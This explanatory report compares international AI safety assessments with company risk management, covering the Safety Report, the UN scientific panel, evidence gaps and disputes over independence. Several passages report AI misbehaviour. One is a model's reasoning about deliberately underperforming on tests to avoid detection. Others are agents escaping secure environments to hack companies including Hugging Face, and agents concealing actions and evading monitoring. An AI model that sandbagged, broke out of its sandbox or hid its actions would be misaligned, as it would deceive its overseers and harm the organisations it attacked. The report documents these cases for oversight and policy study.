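# International scientific assessment and corporate risk management for AI: who does what

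## What scientific assessments and company risk management each do

International panels of scientists review the public evidence on the dangers of artificial intelligence and report to governments. The companies that build AI systems test their own products for these dangers and decide whether to release them. Both activities can be called risk assessment, but the panels and the companies work on different questions, use different evidence and have very different powers.

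A scientific assessment is an expert review of existing research that tells decision-makers what researchers know, how confident they are and what they still dispute. The reviewers usually run no experiments of their own. They judge which studies are reliable and what the findings show together. A minister might need this when forty studies disagree about whether chatbots help criminals. The main assessment of this kind in AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), or the Safety Report for short. It describes itself as a synthesis of existing research and makes no specific policy recommendations.

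Scientific assessments deliberately avoid prescribing actions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) presents this approach as a model for AI researchers. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that scientists who prescribe actions risk their credibility and get drawn into international politics. As a result of this restraint, an assessment can produce a clear finding that nobody has a duty to act on.

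### The risk management cycle

In corporate risk management, a company identifies, measures, limits and monitors the risks of its own activities. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the most general description of this process. *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, sets out one procedure for organisations of any size in any industry. It is guidance only, and ISO says companies cannot use it to obtain a certificate.

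For example, staff at a company about to release a model that writes computer code first decide which products and uses to assess and how much risk the company will accept, which is its risk tolerance. They then identify what could go wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of criminals who use AI to harvest email addresses, write malicious software and draft convincing phishing messages, and who then extort ransoms from small firms. The staff analyse how likely such harm is and how bad it would be, using tests of the model, records of past incidents and expert judgement. If the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance, they treat it, perhaps by training the model to refuse certain requests or by limiting who can use it, and then estimate again. They repeat this until the remaining risk is within the tolerance or the company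 gives up on the release. After a release, they monitor what users do with the model, because attackers change their methods and the original estimate may have been wrong.

Some older industries state their risk tolerance as a number. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes an equivalent for AI, such as a chance of at most 10 percent per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. It then proposes converting the tolerance into paired thresholds, so that once a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous ability, its safeguards must reach a matching strength. Anyone who has set the tolerance and the score can derive the minimum safeguard.

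The derivation is only as reliable as the estimate linking a test score to real-world harm, and there is little evidence to support that estimate. Ziosi and colleagues point out that capability tests show what a model can do, which is not the same as how much risk it poses. In any case, Campos and colleagues found in 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly stated a tolerance in this form.

### Risk to the company and risk from the company

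ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the organisation's own objectives. It defines a consequence as an outcome that affects those objectives. Read literally, these definitions count harm to a stranger only if it affects the company's objectives. In product safety, ISO/IEC Guide 51, which Ziosi and colleagues prefer for AI, instead defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

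A company can reduce the risk to itself without reducing the risk it imposes on others. Insurance against lawsuits, for example, protects the company but leaves everyone else as exposed as before, which is why Ziosi and colleagues do not count a transfer of risk as mitigation. The company's size also matters, because it cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing $10 billion of damage, and its maker has $1 billion to lose. The expected harm to society is $10 million a year, but the expected loss to the company is at most $1 million. A safeguard that removes the danger for $2 million a year would save the public far more than it costs, but shareholders would lose money on it. A well-run firm may therefore neglect the risk it imposes on others, because its shareholders pay managers to look after the risk to the firm.

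Corporate risk management can cover harm to the public. A company bears part of the harm it causes through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. ISO's definition of risk also allows a company to adopt public safety as an objective, which its ordinary risk management process then covers. But someone inside the company has to set that objective and defend it when it costs money.

The table compares scientific assessment with corporate risk management as the two usually operate.

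| | Scientific assessment | Corporate risk management |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | What does the evidence show, and how sure are experts? | Is the risk within our limit, and what do we change if it is not? |
| Object examined | A whole class of technology and its effects | One company's own products and operations |
| Access to private information | Little beyond what companies choose to share | Extensive for the company's own systems, little for its rivals' |
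| Power to act | None; governments decide | Can restrict, delay or cancel a product |
| Timetable | A publication cycle of one year to several years | Continuous, with a peak before each release |
| Answers to | The governments that commissioned it, and other scientists | The board and shareholders, and regulators where the law gives them a role |

### Who should do what

In theory, these differences suggest a division of labour. Some questions about hazards apply to every company's models, such as whether AI advice helps a novice make a pathogen, or whether models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Every company benefits from the answers, so no single company has much reason to pay for the research and publish it. This research is therefore a job for public science. Testing and safeguarding a particular product suits the company that makes it, because that company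 has the model, the usage records and the authority to hold back a release.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this split that came up at a workshop of 22 experts. Some participants wanted developers to produce the baseline estimate of a risk and outsiders with independent information to check, challenge or extend it. Participants also raised the condition that an organisation that sells services to a developer should not later audit that developer.

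Neither scientists nor companies should decide how much risk society accepts. Scientists may be able to estimate that an activity will kill one person in a million each year, but no further study will establish whether the benefits justify those deaths. A company can decide what losses it will bear itself, but here the losses fall on other people. Campos and colleagues would in principle give the decision to regulators who act through democratically legitimate processes, as in aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable accident rate and companies have to meet it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes a similar position and cites a survey of AI experts by Uuk and colleagues, in which between 51 and 78 percent agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. The low end of that range is a bare majority, and AI experts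 have no special authority on questions of values.

Facts and values are also harder to separate than this scheme implies. Jackson and colleagues observe that a regulator enforcing a limit may need cautious, upper-bound estimates, while someone choosing between safeguards can often manage with lower-bound ones. An analyst who chooses between these estimates is therefore also deciding how cautious to be.

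### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

An assessment needs more than accuracy to be used. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how research reached decision-makers in American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded that the intended users must find information credible, salient and legitimate, an argument they also published in a journal article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003). Information is credible if users find it scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and salient if it bears on a decision they face and arrives in time for it. It is legitimate if they regard the process that produced it as fair, unbiased and attentive to their own interests and circumstances.

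Failing a single test can be enough to make an assessment ineffective. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that held little interest for its main audience, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, and they largely ignored it. The early IPCC had a legitimacy problem, as participants from developing countries began to ask why so few of their scientists were involved. Improving one quality often weakens another. If officials help choose the questions, for example, the answers will be more useful to them, but the science will look more political. Cash and colleagues do not try to determine how little of any quality is too little, and their cases come from environment and development policy, so for AI their scheme works better as a checklist than as a way to predict whether an assessment will succeed.

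The criteria of salience, credibility and legitimacy also apply to a company's own findings once the company asks outsiders to rely on them. A developer's tests of its newest model are highly salient. Their credibility is harder to establish when the developer chose the tests and stood to gain from passing them. Legitimacy is harder still, because the people exposed to the risk had no part in the process.

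### Six problems where the two meet

Each institution needs things from the other, and the exchange tends to fail in the same six ways.

Companies privately hold much of the best evidence about what the newest models can do and how people use them. Pouget and colleagues note that the 2024 interim edition of the Safety Report relied on published sources and had no mechanism for taking in proprietary data. Each company also lacks some evidence, because it can monitor its own users but cannot see the misuse that its rivals have detected.

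An IPCC cycle typically takes five to seven years and the Safety Report appears about once a year, while AI companies release new models every few months. Faster assessments would not fully solve this problem, because the evidence is also slow to arrive. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive data.

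The same term can have different meanings. In cybersecurity, threat modelling is the study of who might attack a system and how. In AI, Ziosi and colleagues note, people sometimes use the term for the study of how the system might harm others. A reader who moves between the two literatures can mistake a finding about a model's security against attack for one about public safety.

People at AI companies and on international panels may gain from softening what they report. Jackson and colleagues argue that frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems. Fear of liability adds to these reasons when a company has found a danger it can't yet fix. International panels face pressure from governments that would prefer milder conclusions.

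A risk that is tolerable at one company may be intolerable across an industry. If each of ten companies has an independent 1 percent chance per year of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is nearly 10 percent, even though each company can truthfully report a risk of 1 percent. Many developers also measure only marginal risk, the increase over some baseline. When the baseline is a competitor's latest model, each release appears to add little risk, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise undetected.

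Some decisions are assigned to no one, and risk tolerance is the clearest example. Assessment authors decline to recommend one, and in many places no regulator has set one. Campos and colleagues observe that developers then set the tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, in a form that most outsiders cannot interpret.

Both institutions are new in AI. The UK government, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union, commissioned the first edition of what became the Safety Report at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks, which are policies on the dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds one. The other 13 agreed to publish theirs by February 2025.

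## The International AI Safety Report and its use of company evidence

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Bletchley. It has since appeared as an interim report in 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026, and two shorter "Key Updates" in late 2025. Independent experts write it, and no AI company can veto the text. But the experts review existing research, and for many findings about the newest models they have to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

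### How the Safety Report is made

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the Safety Report and led a team of more than 30 writers for the 2026 edition. More than 100 experts took part, including advisers. The UK government's AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. An Expert Advisory Panel comments on the drafts. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries each nominated a panel member, as did the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

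Outside specialists comment on early drafts of the text, and then the panel, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society comment on a combined draft. The writers decide which comments to adopt. In the front matter, Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team had "full discretion" over the content, that the panel gave technical feedback only, and that the Chair has ultimate responsibility. The second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) repeats the statement about the Chair. Governments therefore commission the work and nominate reviewers but do not approve the wording.

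The report's front matter lists reviewers from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. None of the writers gives an AI developer as an affiliation, although one works at Apollo Research, which tests developers' models for dangerous behaviour. Consulting companies is useful because they can correct mistakes about their own systems, but they can also use the review to argue for milder wording. The front matter doesn't include their comments, so readers can't tell from it what the companies asked for or how often the writers agreed.

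Over time the series has focused more on the companies' own work. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covered technical ways to reduce risk and left out political, legal and social ones. The 2026 edition has a long section on how companies identify, assess and govern risk. It also narrows the subject to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and drops topics such as bias, privacy and copyright that the 2025 edition included. The narrower scope probably makes the Safety Report more useful to governments, but it also makes the report more dependent on developers, because outsiders have had the least time to study the newest models and often have the least access to them.

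### Findings about company practice

Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues consider these the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but are unsure how much they achieve. Most of the frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standard external audit exists. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies fulfilled some much better than others. Outsiders also have no established way to check, before a release, a company's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

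That judgement depends partly on tests, which predict real-world behaviour poorly. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap". In one study they cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. This made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models. A company looking only at benchmarks would have seen no reason to hold them back. In another study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers.

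Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognize when a prompt is a test. Bengio and colleagues reproduce two examples from OpenAI's o3, a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In one, testers asked the model questions on dangerous subjects and told it that it might lose some of its abilities if it scored well. Its written reasoning included the option to "purposely degrade performance to avoid detection". In the other, testers gave it unrealistic tasks to see whether it would falsely mark them as complete, and it wrote that the tasks made no sense and might be a test.

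If a model scores below its real ability, its developer may wrongly conclude that it needs no extra safeguards. Evaluators have had partial success designing tests that catch or reduce such behaviour. Bengio and colleagues warn that penalising it can instead produce models whose outputs evade monitoring. The examples come from artificial settings, so they don't establish how often this distorts ordinary testing before a release. Still, a model that passed its safety tests may behave differently outside them.

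Outsiders can seldom settle such doubts themselves, because developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems they found during development and their models' scores in internal tests. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure. But the missing information matters for safety. For example, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can prevent a model from learning about biological threats. Someone who does not know what was in the data cannot tell whether a developer took that precaution. Leading companies also have internal models that are more capable than any they offer the public, and outside researchers cannot study those unless a company gives them access.

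In many sciences, a second laboratory could repeat a doubtful experiment, but few universities could afford to do so with a leading AI model, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that would take the largest training runs past $1 billion by 2027.

### Where the evidence on cyberattacks comes from

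In their reference list, Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside any work that a for-profit AI company published, or that has more than half its authors at such a company. In the 2026 chapter on cyberattacks, 32 of the 92 cited works (35 percent) carry the asterisk. This share is only a rough measure of how much the chapter depends on company evidence. It misses papers on which company staff made up half the authors or fewer, and it counts a passing reference the same as the only source for a major finding. The table therefore traces five of the chapter's main findings to the evidence behind them.

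| Finding | Main evidence | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals and state-linked groups use AI in attacks | Reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on misuse of their models | Hardly, because the account records are private |
| One attacker automated 80–90 percent of the effort in an intrusion | A single report by Anthropic | Hardly, for the same reason |
| AI systems can find flaws in real software | A US government contest, academic tests and company announcements | Largely, where the results and the flaws are public |
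| AI systems cannot reliably carry out long attacks alone | Academic experiments and Anthropic's published test results | Partly, for models that researchers can obtain |
| AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks is uncertain | Reports by security firms and public agencies | Partly, because much of the underlying data is private |

The International AI Safety Report relies most on company evidence for its first two findings, which concern what attackers are actually doing. It cites two reports by OpenAI and one each by Google and Anthropic on state-linked groups, and it cites Anthropic and Google on the sale of ready-made AI hacking tools in criminal marketplaces. It attributes the 80–90 percent figure to "one AI developer", and only the reference list identifies that developer as Anthropic, which was writing about the misuse of its own models.

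One reason to believe these reports is that a company does not obviously benefit from announcing that hackers found its product useful. Another is that several companies have described similar activity. But a company can also use a threat report to advertise how capable its model is and how closely it watches for abuse. Outsiders cannot see the cases that a company missed or decided not to publish. Some attackers also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, where no developer can observe them. The published cases are good evidence that AI-assisted attacks happen, but they cannot be used to estimate reliably how many there are.

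Security firms have a different bias. The chapter draws on reports from companies such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Zscaler, which sell protection and so have a reason to stress the danger. Zscaler reported that the volume of data stolen by ten major ransomware groups had risen by 92.7 percent. Bengio and colleagues treat such increases cautiously, because a rise in recorded attacks could mean that AI is helping attackers but could also reflect better detection or causes unrelated to AI. They conclude that AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks remains uncertain. This conclusion is useful coming from people with nothing to sell, because neither the developers nor the security firms have much reason to dwell on that uncertainty.

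The evidence on what AI systems can do is more varied. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems searched real software for flaws that the organisers had planted, so the organisers could score the results objectively. Bengio and colleagues report that one system found 77 percent of the flaws. The summary at the start of the chapter also places the agent with the 77 percent score in the top 5 percent of more than 400 mostly human teams, but the later account of the DARPA contest omits that ranking, which shows that even public results can be hard to follow through a long synthesis.

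Outsiders can sometimes check part of a company's claim. For example, Google announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had helped identify a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. The US government's public database of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw, so anyone can confirm that it existed, but Google remains the main source for the agent's part in finding it.

Outside testers have also found abilities that developers' tests missed. The security company XBOW reported that GPT-5 was far better at hacking once XBOW connected it to additional software. XBOW sells AI hacking tools, so it too had something to gain from the result. The finding still suggests that a developer can underestimate its own model without hiding anything, by testing it with weaker tools than an attacker would use.

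More independent tests would therefore improve the evidence on capabilities, but they would not show how attackers use the models. For that, outsiders would need information from the companies' monitoring, including the cases they now leave out of their reports.

### Keeping up with new models

The Safety Report's writers acknowledge that one edition a year is not enough. In his foreword to the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), Bengio writes that significant changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. He and the 2026 edition's two lead writers repeated the point in an opinion article for the general public, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

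Their remedy was to publish Key Updates between full editions. The first covered new capabilities and their consequences for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight of AI. It came out on 15 October 2025, and the second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The next full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. It was meant to inform a summit in India later that month, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Governments received three publications in less than four months, after more than eight months without one.

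Shorter reports can't speed up the research they review or make companies publish their findings. The full edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so some of its material was already out of date when the edition came out.

The cyberattack chapter soon became outdated. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world, and judged that AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of steps. Six months later, *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described how AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. In July, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and had reviewed the 2026 Safety Report.

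Whether these incidents count as fully autonomous attacks depends on details such as how much people or the test setup helped the agents. Even so, an official who relied on the February chapter that August would have underestimated what AI agents could do. The chapter also deals mainly with people who use AI to commit crimes, whereas these agents belonged to the developers. The evidence that corrects the chapter also came partly from a company, since OpenAI published its own account of the Hugging Face incident.

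Companies also kept releasing new models. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a single July issue of the same newsletter, covered releases from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. OpenAI had first limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concern about their cyber capabilities.

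Unlike a review of published research, an assessment before release can produce evidence about a particular model while there is still time to delay its release. But most of the countries that nominated experts to the Safety Report have no leading AI developer and little power to ask for a delay. A shared public assessment, even a late one, may be the best evidence they have.

### The evidence dilemma

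Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 edition around the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for stronger evidence. The UN Panel described the same problem in its preliminary report in July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs that panel, so the two reports are not fully independent.

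Acting early and waiting can both go wrong. Some governance schemes single out powerful models by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power each time it answers a question, so a threshold based on training alone may miss some capable models. Governments that wrote such a threshold into law acted on an understanding of the technology that soon changed. Waiting can also cause harm, some of it permanent. For instance, once a developer has released an open-weight model, it cannot recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability.

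Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a disaster costing $500 million, and experts put the chance of the disaster at 5 percent. The expected loss without the safeguard is $25 million, so the safeguard is worth buying even though the disaster will probably never happen. A government that waited for proof that the disaster was more likely than not would not buy the safeguard.

Now suppose that a $1 million study could establish whether the danger is real. If the study is certain to finish in time, waiting has an expected cost of $1.5 million, which is the price of the study plus a 5 percent chance of having to buy the $10 million safeguard. Waiting is then better than buying the safeguard at once. But suppose that, if the danger is real, the disaster has an even chance of striking before the study is finished. The expected cost of waiting rises to $13.75 million, and the government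 should buy the safeguard now. The decision depends on both how likely the harm is and how fast the evidence arrives.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that a high standard of proof tends to favour inaction. They accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that the available evidence is skewed, because companies disclose selectively and researchers find it easier to document harms that are simple to measure or have happened before. A government that acts only on well-documented harms will therefore keep neglecting other kinds. The paper also compares calls for evidence-based AI policy with earlier debates about tobacco and fossil fuels, in which industries used demands for more evidence to delay regulation.

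The point about selective disclosure is the strongest part of this argument. The cyberattack chapter shows that companies that new rules would affect hold much of the evidence about misuse. If regulators must prove harm before they can demand information, but need that information to prove harm, they may never be able to do either.

The historical comparison is less convincing. By the mid-1960s, the tobacco industry was disputing strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. For several AI risks, there is little scientific evidence, and people with no commercial interest can reasonably ask for more. A company's motive for demanding evidence also doesn't affect whether the evidence is good enough.

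Casper and his co-authors conclude that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify and study the risks. Among other measures, they propose registering models, requiring independent risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. Similarly, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as respond to it. Its proposals include encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring them to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and legally protecting outside researchers who test models in good faith. Casper and Bommasani both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations.

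Measures of this kind avoid part of the dilemma because they help regulators relax the rules with more confidence if a risk proves small and find out sooner if it proves large. Most are also easier to reverse than a ban. However, reporting takes staff time, which burdens small developers most, and detailed disclosures about a model's weaknesses could help attackers. Governments would also need experts who can judge what the companies send them.

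More reporting will not solve every problem with the evidence. A law can require a company to test its model, but if the model behaves differently under test, the results may still mislead. Incident reports reflect real use, but they arrive only after something has gone wrong. That may be acceptable for online fraud, where governments can learn from many small cases, but not for engineered pandemics, where the first confirmed case could itself be a catastrophe. To prevent such a pandemic, governments will have to rely on indirect evidence, such as laboratory studies of how much an AI system helps a novice.

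## The UN scientific panel and the dispute over its independence

About 30 countries support the Safety Report. The United Nations has 193 member states, most of which have no leading AI developer and few officials who could check a developer's claims. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) to serve all member states. Critics were questioning the Panel's independence less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members.

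### The mandate

The idea for the panel came from an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General. According to Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, the advisers spent nearly a year studying international discussions of AI and concluded that these needed a factual, scientific basis.

General Assembly resolution 79/325 gives the Panel 40 members with three-year terms, the first of which end in February 2029. The members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. They must publish a report every year and may add thematic briefs. Like the IPCC, the Panel may inform policy but not prescribe it.

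The resolution also limits the Panel to civilian uses of AI. The *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and any chemical or biological misuse that concerns the military. This boundary is artificial for general-purpose models, since a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an air force's. Before releasing such a model, a company has to consider the military dangers that the Panel may not assess as well as the civilian ones.

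The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States opposed. Secretary-General António Guterres said the Panel would let all countries engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity (Euronews, 2026). The US delegation objected that the Panel exceeded the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate how AI is governed.

The Panel has no formal power to impose rules. But it reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting created by the same resolution, and a government that opposes international rules might reasonably worry that agreed findings will lead to them. The vote leaves the Panel without the political support of the United States, the country that matters most to AI. By the Panel's own figures, the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025.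 Two Americans nevertheless serve on the Panel, because members do not represent their governments.

The members first met in March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They wrote the preliminary report in about three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. The report came out on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. UN News (2026) described the Dialogue beforehand as two days of discussion among governments, companies, academics and civil society. Delegates had little time to absorb the findings, but the Panel has offered to consider the Dialogue's outcomes and take on new tasks from member states. Its next annual report will inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the UN Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

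### What the Panel found about companies

The UN Panel notes in its preliminary report that leading developers have begun to hold back models that exceed risk thresholds, which the developers define themselves without standardized tests or outside verification. Developers also design most of the methods for evaluating safety, and government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some laws require disclosure, but the Panel concludes that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

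These findings rest on a narrow set of sources. The Panel cites two Anthropic publications from April 2026 for the lack of outside verification, and the 2026 Safety Report, which Bengio also chaired, for the dependence on goodwill. This is not improper, but a minister who finds the same conclusion in both reports should not count it as two pieces of evidence.

The Panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, including binding laws, technical standards, codes of ethics and developers' voluntary commitments. It judges them fragmented, concentrated at the corporate level and rarely designed to measure their own effects. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs, such as the number of employees a company has trained in safety. That number does not establish that the company's products harm fewer people. The Panel calls the evidence of real-world effectiveness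 thin and plans a brief on the subject.

The instruments may work even though the evidence for them is thin. For rare disasters, it may be impossible to get good evidence from experience alone. Suppose a safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. A decade without a disaster would be about 82 percent likely without the safeguard and 90 percent likely with it, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from ten quiet years about whether the safeguard works. Regulators would have to test the safeguard directly, which requires the company's cooperation or a legal right of access.

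The Panel calls structured dialogue between frontier developers, governments and scientists "critical". Such talks already take place at AI summits, in standards bodies and at the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but the Panel finds these venues partial and ad hoc. It calls a permanent UN platform "one promising option". This comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which hosts the Panel. The platform could also give the Panel a regular way to ask companies about unpublished evidence.

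In July, Common Dreams, a US news site, reported that the UN and its telecommunications agency were convening the new AI for Good Global Commission, a separate body that includes technology executives. The chief executive of Salesforce and the president of Rwanda co-chair it, and its members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. As long as the commission and the Panel stay separate, governments can consult the companies through the commission without giving them a say over the Panel's findings.

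### A brief on a company's failure

The Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief examines the incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems. It appeared about two months after the agents' activity ended in July. The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

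The Panel gained some of that speed by checking less. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and thematic briefs generally undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank.

The brief also makes a good case for an international panel by pointing out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Staff at one company may treat a single case of an agent evading its monitoring as a fluke, but someone who hears of ten such cases at ten companies will look for a common cause. However, the Panel can only look for patterns among incidents that become public, and here both companies had chosen to disclose a great deal.

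In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It is more worried about how developers now train agents, because the training can produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, disregard safety rules they have understood and conceal their actions. Researchers use the term misalignment for this kind of mismatch between an AI system's goals and its developers' intentions.

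Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the Panel has its priorities backwards. They say OpenAI built a system that gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced the rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. In their view, describing this as a fault in the model shifts blame away from the company. They also object to language that implies human motives, such as a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the benefit of the group. They prefer to rely on corporate liability, which can be applied without settling whether AI might one day escape human control.

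The brief is less one-sided than this suggests. It includes a disclaimer, which the critics quote, that words such as "cheat" imply no humanlike mind and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". Poor security and misalignment can also both be present. A company with poor security is responsible for what happens as a result, and better training would not excuse it. But the company still needs to know why its agent was trying to get past the security, which better security would not explain.

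The critics' argument about liability is stronger. The brief mentions lawsuits as a way to make companies bear the cost of unsafe activity, then discusses the difficulty of proving causation and defining reasonable care. Scientists with no authority to prescribe policy can't decide whether OpenAI was negligent. But a reader could still see the incident as mainly a research problem, when courts and regulators also have a role in dealing with it.

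In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) made a similar complaint about the preliminary report, objecting that the report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. But the article also quotes with approval a line deep in the report that identifies design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm.

### Donors and conflicts of interest

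The argument over independence began a week after the preliminary report appeared. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the Panel named its donors but did not disclose how much they had given, in what form or on what conditions, and did not publish declarations of its members' interests. The paper reported no evidence of capture and did not question the members' integrity, but it objected that the public had no way to check the Panel's independence.

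The report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Panel's secretariat writes that the members could not have done their work without these contributions.

The dispute sharpened on 25 September, four days after the brief on the OpenAI incident. In the British newspaper Byline Times, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed, naming OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

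The allegation rests on one newspaper's investigation, and the donor list can neither confirm nor refute it. The list does not show what else each donor has funded, and money can reach members by routes that would never appear in the Panel's accounts, such as a grant to a member's laboratory. Full declarations by the members would do much to settle the matter.

A conflict of interest is a circumstance that could bias someone's judgement, so acknowledging one is not the same as admitting bias. The Panel's publications show little sign that anyone has protected the companies. The preliminary report criticises developers for evaluating their own work, and the first brief is about an embarrassing failure at OpenAI. But donors and employers can influence which subjects a panel chooses as well as what it says about them. Tucker and his co-authors ask why the preliminary report gives so much space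 to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and so little to the everyday harms of existing systems. In their later article, they argue that alarming stories about AI agents help companies advertise how powerful their models are, which would mean that a report criticising a company could still benefit it.

The UN's general assurances do not resolve the dispute over the panel's independence, because they cover who may give the members orders but not who pays their salaries or funds their research. A July press release from the UN Panel describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". The September release adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the findings need no UN approval.

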